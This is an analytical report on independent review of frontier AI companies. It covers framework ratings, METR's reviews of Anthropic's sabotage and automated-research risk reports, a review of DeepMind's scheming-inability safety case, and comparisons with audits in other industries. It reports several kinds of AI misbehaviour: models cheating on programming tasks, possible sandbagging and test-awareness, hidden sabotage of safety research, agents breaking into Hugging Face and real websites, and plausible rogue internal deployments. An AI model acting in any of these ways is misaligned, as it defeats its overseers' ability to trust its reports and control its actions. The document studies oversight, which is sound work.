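The agreement on the other three companies is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, so both organisations seem to have started from much the same idea of good risk management. They also judged different documents. Anthropic came first in both ratings, but SaferAI scored the policy it had in May 2025, while the institute's experts graded the company after it had dropped its commitment to pause.

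The totals can also hide agreement. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having the Safety Advisory Group, its highest mark for any company's advisory committee. It gave OpenAI only 50% on a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, noting that leadership can decide without the group. The institute objected to much the same weakness.

### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI weighted its criteria by how important it judged them to be, and the ranking depends on those weights. If governance were left out and the other three dimensions were weighted equally, OpenAI would lead with about 33%, ahead of Anthropic at 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. Anyone who thinks committees and reporting lines matter less than safeguards could reasonably prefer that order.

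Individual marks also depend on who gives them. SaferAI's reviewers started from marks a colleague had already given, which makes agreement more likely than if each had marked independently. SaferAI acknowledges that the line between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp. In its study, G42's commitment to internal audits gets 10% in one passage, 25% in another and 50% in an appendix, probably because of changes between drafts.

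Errors like this mostly average out over 65 criteria. The appendix's totals differ from the main text's by no more than one point, so the gap between Anthropic and the median company is probably real. The institute's experts may have disagreed more than SaferAI's researchers did, but their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C represents seven Cs or a mixture of Bs and Fs.

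Both organisations also reward companies for writing things down. Amazon got 74% for protecting its models against theft, after describing its security over nearly three pages and naming particular encryption standards. xAI got 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". These marks are based on what the companies wrote, so they don't establish that Amazon's security is better, though it may well be. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire fills some gaps, but it relies on companies to report on themselves.

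Neither rater is disinterested. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. These are only two of 37 indicators, but they mean that a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The panel also includes advocates such as Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode campaigns for AI regulation. People who study these dangers closely are often worried about them, so a neutral panel of experts would be hard to assemble. Such a panel might well give higher grades but rank the companies in the same order.

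SaferAI has a different conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped write G42's framework, then ranked it third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. This needn't involve favouritism, since a framework written with help from the people who chose the criteria would naturally score well on them. But SaferAI was partly marking its own work, which critics accuse AI developers of doing.

### Objections and replies

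Developers could reasonably raise several objections, most of which SaferAI answers in its study. One is that a company may be more careful in private than its published framework suggests. SaferAI replies that it chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, and that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a careful company that publishes little from a careless one. Another objection is that detailed promises create legal risk. SaferAI replies that this risk is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

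A developer could also complain that it is unfair to measure a young industry against nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to improve. SaferAI accepts that low scores partly reflect the industry's youth, and describes its criteria as an aspirational benchmark. Its imaginary developer partly answers the complaint, since that company would use only clauses that real companies have already written. But companies outside the leading five have the highest mark on 24 of the 65 criteria, and a company can easily promise to pause at a level of capability it doesn't expect to reach. SaferAI suggests that these companies may be under less pressure to carry out what they promise.

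The hardest objection to answer is that firm promises can be harmful, which was Karnofsky's argument for dropping Anthropic's commitment to pause. If he is right, SaferAI rewards companies for a kind of promise that can make their risk assessments less honest. SaferAI grants that flexible language may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but considers it a bigger problem when outsiders use the framework to hold the company to account, as is increasingly expected under new laws in California and the European Union.

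### Scores and conduct

A rating would be more useful if it predicted how a company will behave. SaferAI leaves the question of whether ratings do this to future research, and the cases so far aren't encouraging. The question would be difficult to settle with so few companies, especially since the more open ones also reveal more of their failures.

SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% for its policy of halting development when safeguards fell short, but Anthropic abandoned that commitment before the revised study came out. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI still gave xAI's next framework, from August 2025, 75% for its commitment to report risks publicly. Both ratings may be fair assessments of the text, but they poorly reflected what the companies did.

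The Future of Life Institute considers companies' conduct as well as their promises, including how they respond to serious incidents. It named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, but its evidence ended about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The institute's written advice was more apt, because it had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before they were in broad use, rather than afterwards.

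Ratings are more useful for finding changes in the promises themselves. SaferAI compared two versions of xAI's framework and found that the company had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and had replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had removed the names of the three councils involved in approving its response plans, leaving only an "appropriate governance function". It had also begun to allow deployment to be justified by comparison with competitors' risk. According to SaferAI, neither company explained these changes clearly, and few readers would have found them without comparing the versions line by line.

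A rating of a framework can't show whether a particular model is safe enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and decided the same month to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, with the same Preparedness Framework in force. SaferAI's method would give that framework the same score both times. The Future of Life Institute includes some tests of models, such as Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, but it counts the results toward a grade for the whole company. To judge whether OpenAI was right about either model, someone would have to examine the evidence and the argument for that model.

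## Outside reviews of safety cases and risk reports

A few outsiders have examined companies' arguments that particular models pose little risk. METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's, and a team of safety specialists has reviewed one that Google DeepMind published. METR has also assessed the danger from AI agents inside four companies.

For each major claim in a developer's argument, METR asks whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself believes the claim given everything else it knows. METR can therefore believe that a model is safe enough and still find the developer's argument too weak to show it.

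### What reviewers learn from access

METR's first review was a trial run. It covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argues that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe, such as hiding a weakness in the company's code or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. The report describes the exercise as practice for obligations that might come later. Anthropic (2025) stated that the report was not "load-bearing" under its safety policy, because Opus 4 hadn't reached the relevant threshold.

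Anthropic's three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted across conversations.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review took about ten weeks from 20 August. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm each one.

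One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but stop writing them down, which would falsely reassure staff who read its reasoning. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the published text could not have found this error, and Anthropic might not have found it if METR had not asked.

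METR also wanted to check the company's answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. That person's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. It therefore relied on Anthropic's word for a good deal, which is easier to accept in a voluntary pilot than in a review that a release depends on.

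An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had improved its report, although some of the remaining issues were new. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning about them. METR thought this unlikely and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

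METR had similar access when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR worked for about three weeks from 11 February, read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions.

Some of Anthropic's private answers settled METR's doubts, but one also raised a new concern. Opus 4.6 had done much better than earlier models in a test of whether a model can complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had flaws nobody had caught.

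METR could also tell the public something about the redacted passages. It judged that revealing them would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving anyone's understanding of the risk, though it thought the company could safely publish some information from one of them.

### A sound conclusion and an adequate argument

In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it was less convinced by some of the claims Anthropic had used to reach that conclusion.

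The weakest claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests of its behaviour. METR marked itself "uncertain" about this for two reasons. First, a model may behave well only because it recognises that a test is artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how much it mattered. Second, METR knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably at over twice the rate of its predecessor, although METR warned that its comparison was not rigorous. Cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage, but an assessment that missed one kind of misbehaviour could have missed others.

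METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The company relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees. The same survey was central to the next argument METR reviewed, which supported its conclusion less well.

That argument appeared in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concerned automated research. The fear is that a model able to do the work of scientists could speed up AI development, or the development of weapons, faster than anyone could respond. Anthropic reasoned in roughly four steps:

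1. None of the 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.
2. Opus 4.6 is therefore not close to automating AI research fully.
3. AI research serves as an early indicator for other fields, so the model isn't close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

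METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects to almost every step in the report's argument. The survey was too coarse because the lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 45% chance and someone who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance would have ticked the same box, so even 16 identical answers couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR was also sceptical, because of its earlier experiments, that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

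The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic introduced the survey as a main input on "ruling out" a higher danger level, and put the crucial question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Even so, three of the 16 employees initially answered that the model would probably meet the threshold within three months, and two that it already could. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the employees whose answers had been reassuring, and reported that the five had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

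One of the five never directly gave a new answer, but Anthropic had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review. METR had also written in March that all five had changed their answers. It learned otherwise only through further correspondence with Anthropic, so even a reviewer with unusual access repeated the company's mistake for a while.

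METR also disputed the inference from the second step to the fourth. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, AI research could go much faster, with many of the dangers of full automation, even if people still chose the direction of research. On the third step, METR thought AI research probably was an early indicator for other fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue for this, for example by comparing models with human experts in several sciences.

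METR still agreed with the report's conclusion. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by then people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can automate dangerous research. A survey like Anthropic's would come out reassuring 90% of the time if the model couldn't do this, and 60% of the time if it could, since an employee who thinks the odds are slightly under even still gives the reassuring answer. After a reassuring survey, the chance that the model is dangerous is

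(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 7%.

A 7% chance that the model is dangerous is not "very low". Suppose a harmless model would have a 95% chance of going through months of public use without alarming reports, and a dangerous model only a 5% chance. After months without such reports, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 7% to about 0.4%. Without the survey it would have fallen to 0.6%, so almost all the reassurance comes from the months of use.

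An inadequate argument matters even when the conclusion is right, because a company will probably use the same method again. The survey could have given the same reassuring result for a model that employees thought had a 40% chance of replacing a researcher. METR recommended using a larger sample and neutral wording, and either adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents choose any percentage.

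### What they could have said before release

METR based both 2026 verdicts partly on evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. Outside evidence made a bigger difference in May. Without it, METR would probably have asked for much more information, and it would have classed some issues as "critical" if Anthropic couldn't supply enough. METR applies that label, which it used in neither review, to problems serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion.

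Before the release, then, METR could probably have endorsed the sabotage report, though with less confidence, but not the section on automated research. It would have concluded that Anthropic hadn't made its case in that section, not that the model was dangerous. Anthropic might then have offered better evidence. During the review, it shared details of how staff used the model, examples of the model's mistakes, and scores on a general measure of capability. METR found these helpful but still thought it needed evidence from outside the company.

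METR could have gathered some of that outside evidence earlier by running its own tests on an unreleased model, if it had received access in time. Evidence from months of public use isn't available before a release, but a limited trial would provide a smaller amount of the same evidence.

A few weeks of use without a public incident is also better evidence for METR's view of what Opus 4.6 could do than for its view of what the model might be hiding. If the model could do the work of a research team, some of its many users would probably have noticed and talked about it. But a model that was sabotaging safety research would try not to be noticed, and much of its opportunity for sabotage would be inside Anthropic, where the public can't look.

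Waiting for this evidence also has a drawback, because the developer may have a more capable model by the time the review is finished. METR began its review of automated research on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and finished on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that its verdict on Opus 4.6 did not apply to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) describes the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary releases.

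### Reviewing a published safety case

The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to work mostly from what the company had published. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce; City St George's, University of London; and SaferAI, which also rates frameworks. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

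Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers don't share. It reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and what setting it is in, to cause such harm. It then reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tasks meant to measure both abilities.

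The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument openly and releasing its tests, but they couldn't tell what some of the central terms meant. The safety case didn't define "severe harm". In other work, the company had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the details to society. The reviewers replied that until society agrees on a definition, the company has to state which harms its argument covers. They used their own definition, which was losses above $1bn, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

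The definition of severe harm affects how strong the reviewers' counter-examples are. They cited two incidents to challenge the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2bn or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost over $460m in 2012 when faulty software sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike outage clearly meets the reviewers' definition, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half their financial threshold. Neither loss comes close to OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

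Google DeepMind could therefore answer that it meant much larger disasters. That might make the premise defensible, but the company would still need evidence for it. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or case studies, only a short argument that oversight has worked on human employees. But an AI system can act faster than an employee, run in many copies at once, and produce more work than people could realistically check.

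Google DeepMind also left out much of the description of the system and its setting. Readers couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and filters around it. A model that can't stay hidden during a short test might do better with long-term memory and access to other software. The claim applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Android, Search and Gmail. The same model could do far more damage if deployed across Google, so an argument that is strong enough for a few teams may be too weak for the whole company.

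The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Google DeepMind had offered no proof that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming on the tests. Developers also want their products to understand their situation better, so the company was working to improve one of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to state what evidence would show that its safety argument no longer held.

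The reviewers were also unsure whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which are demanding for a research paper, since a paper can reasonably leave gaps for others to fill. Google DeepMind may never have meant this one to justify a release, but in that case readers still don't know what argument the company relied on.

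Unlike METR, these reviewers didn't conclude that the developer was right anyway. They had no private evidence and ran no tests, so they could show that the argument was incomplete but not whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe. They could also offer only a first response to a finished document. They wrote that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions before doing more work. Instead, they spent part of their time writing their own versions of those descriptions.

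### Agents inside four companies

A review of a safety case starts from what the developer chose to argue. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead set its own question and asked it of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. The question was whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

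Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR assessed each company over a set period, from 16 February to 16 March, rather than at a product launch. This timing suits a danger that can arise before a model is released, or even if it never is.

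METR asked whether the agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one robust enough to survive strong security and monitoring. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

This is compatible with METR's agreement, in the same spring, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. A few agents running without permission could be stopped long before they caused a catastrophe. But someone who read only "very low" in the sabotage review might not have guessed that unauthorised agents were plausible.

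The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI itself had started the agents involved, so the incident wasn't quite the one METR had described. But it suggests METR was right to examine agents inside companies and to expect trouble soon.

### Reports without an outside review

Anthropic published its second full risk report on 14 August 2026 without an external review. The report covered events up to 15 July. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have required a review but had not asked for one.

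The report's lack of outside review mattered because Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and revealed a new model, Model 2, which it planned to use only internally. The public could not test Model 2, so there was no outside evidence of the kind that had reassured METR about Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

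Anthropic included a review by Claude, its own model. The review included at least one substantial concern, that developers who know what they will measure may improve the measured results instead of the model's behaviour. But a company's own product can't be as independent as an outside reviewer, however good its criticism is.

Mowshowitz challenged Anthropic's reasoning using the text alone. Anthropic argued that if a model were misaligned across many situations without anyone knowing, safeguards would still be somewhat likely to limit the harm. Mowshowitz replied that if the problem had gone unnoticed, the safeguards had probably already failed. He also rejected Anthropic's claim that its list of eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe was sufficient, since a company tends to prepare for the dangers on its own list. However, he found many of the factual claims hard to evaluate from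 outside.

For example, part of Anthropic's argument was that its monitoring would let it notice a seriously misaligned model. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had not noticed when models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three cases where they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out later through a search prompted by OpenAI's incident. A reviewer with access could have asked which systems the monitoring covered and how Anthropic knew it worked.

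METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons, subjects in which it says it lacks expertise. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had run contractors' conversations with Claude without the filters meant to block help with such weapons. It hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively judged the risk from known weapons less favourably. An outside specialist might have missed the gap too, but could have asked for evidence that the filters covered all conversations. METR's similar question about the chain of thought did expose a mistake.

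Anthropic deserves credit for choosing to disclose these problems. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because the company revealed so much, some of it alarming. A developer can be candid without a reviewer, but readers then have to trust that it hasn't left out anything worse.

### Who controls the review

Developers still have a good deal of control over what reviewers examine and publish. Anthropic asked METR to assess its sabotage reports and one section of a broader report. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set the dates that outsiders could investigate. METR chose the question for its four-company assessment, but it needed the companies to agree to take part. The table shows what power developers had before METR published each review.

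| METR's review | What the developer could do before publication | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot, October 2025 | Check for confidential information | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the review | METR reworded one minor issue |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the review | Nothing |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Withdraw silently, redact or anonymise its own information, and comment on a late draft | METR removed some supporting details and made minor edits |

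Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. The four-company arrangement improved on this by not letting any company block publication. Its drawback was that a company could leave without anyone saying so, so readers can't tell whether a fifth one did.

The more lasting pressure on METR may come from its need for companies to keep giving it access, which it acknowledges affected its decisions. It challenged redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A reader commented on its post, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Because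 METR disclosed these compromises, readers can allow for them, but they still don't know what it left out.

A reviewer who suggests improvements also becomes, to some extent, a co-author. Anthropic revised its sabotage report after seeing METR's draft review in February, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. The public got a better report, but the final review no longer showed how good Anthropic's first version had been. METR therefore published reviews of both versions and recommends reading the review of the original (METR, 2026).

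There are also few reviewers. METR carried out all but one of these reviews, so a blind spot at METR could affect almost everything the public learns from them. More organisations could learn to do the work, since several members of the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's argument had not worked on safety cases before. That review took four person-months, which would be about three weeks for six people working full time, if they could divide the work neatly and the developer answered promptly. One round of review might therefore fit before a release, even a release decided as quickly as Astra's, but several rounds would be harder.

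Even a prompt review wouldn't require a developer to wait for the result. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems, members of Congress asked whether it would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished reviewing the incidents, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers no power to delay a model during a review.

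## What other industries learned about independent judges

AI evaluators depend on developers for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. Auditors in other industries usually depend on payment from the companies they audit. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how this affects their reports and tested a remedy. Official inquiries into three disasters show how safety judgments can go wrong, including when outsiders take part.

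### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures what leaves the factory's chimneys and drains, and reports the readings. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. As safeguards, the court that created the system ruled that a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row and that auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence.

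The prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they hadn't taken. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to change these terms. Their sample was 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

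1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

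Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some factories audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, these auditors had reported 93% of the factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with only 19% of the back-check readings.

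Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories assigned to them under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest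 reporting therefore seems to have changed what factories did mainly where they expected the regulator to act on it.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. Much of the drop in pollution comes from a few very dirty factories, and the estimate falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

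The new system didn't eliminate false reports, and the experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. But the experiment shows that the same auditors can report quite differently when the audited company no longer chooses and pays them and someone checks their work.

### Auditors and rating agencies paid by their clients

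Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and many pay the agencies that rate their debt. The evidence from these industries is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody assigned the raters at random, but it supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of how one credit rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

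They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Auditors have a reputation to protect, since a rating is worth little if investors don't believe it. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can help keep auditors honest, especially in markets with only a few large ones, and found some sign that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more. But they note that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

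Reforms have mostly let audited parties keep hiring their own auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but it didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the securities regulator had recommended this. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, and in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

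### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea operated by Occidental, and killed 167 people. Occidental did not have to submit a safety case for the platform to a regulator. The Department of Energy both inspected offshore platforms and oversaw oil production, which some saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice.

The energy secretary told Parliament that the department's regular inspections of Piper Alpha had found deficiencies, and that some had led to successful prosecutions of Occidental (Hansard, 1990). But Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the regulatory system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety as a whole. The company's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and neither managers nor workers had enough training for a major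 emergency.

Cullen proposed that the operator remain responsible for safety and write a comprehensive safety case, which a regulator would continuously review. He also wanted a single regulator for offshore safety, and the job went to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. Barrell (1992) explains that Cullen wanted a separate division within HSE with its own specialist inspectors, so that the regulator would have expertise as well as authority.

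The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, and some of the industry welcomed the change. Conoco's British safety manager supported a single regulator, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. But a Glasgow professor wrote in The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* that operators had quickly begun to challenge important requirements, especially costly temporary refuges on every platform. He thought it was too soon to judge HSE, but hoped it would be less compliant than the department it replaced.

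It is hard to say how much HSE improved safety by judging the safety cases. According to HSE, the regulations took effect only in May 1993, and operators finished putting the system in place in November 1995. An industry estimate was that operators would already have spent £750m on safety between the disaster and the end of 1990. Any later fall in accidents could be partly due to that spending, to the work of writing safety cases, or to the memory of the disaster.

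The companies HSE regulates still pay for much of its work. HSE sets its hourly rates to recover the full cost of regulating offshore safety (HSE, 2026). Paying the regulator is less of a problem when companies can't choose it, and an oil company, unlike the factories in Gujarat, can't look for a cheaper or more lenient one.

### Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, whose Nimrod project team was responsible for judging it. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the team's independent adviser.

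Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that all three had failed. Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, and the people involved widely assumed that the type was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE left about 40% of the hazards it had identified open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed the work without properly reading BAE's reports, and the project team accepted it. The safety case missed the fire risk that destroyed the aircraft.

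QinetiQ, the outside adviser, was present throughout, but the project team had hired it and everyone expected the same answer. QinetiQ was independent of BAE but didn't do the checking that would have made its independence useful. Haddon-Cave recommended a military airworthiness regulator separate from the people who bought and operated the aircraft, and the ministry created one in 2010.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a regulator with full legal power can also fail. Boeing wrote the safety assessments for the aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it. But the FAA had long authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Supporters of delegation could reasonably argue that these employees knew the aircraft best and that the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself.

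The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. American aviation rules don't allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. But Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as less severe, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The regulator's rule gave little protection because Boeing had concluded from its own analysis that the rule didn't apply.

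Investigators from a US House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. They also found that FAA officials hadn't fully understood how powerful MCAS had become during development. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

Delegation doesn't explain everything, because the FAA also misjudged how much risk to accept while Boeing worked on a software fix. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

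### How Britain sets tolerable risk

A safety regulator can make such decisions more consistent by publishing in advance how much risk is too much. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, divides risks into three groups. Operators must stop or change an activity whose risk is unacceptable, except in unusual circumstances. They needn't usually do more about a risk that is broadly acceptable. Between the two are risks that people may tolerate for the sake of the benefits, as long as operators keep reducing them. HSE gives these guidelines for risks of death:

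| Risk | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
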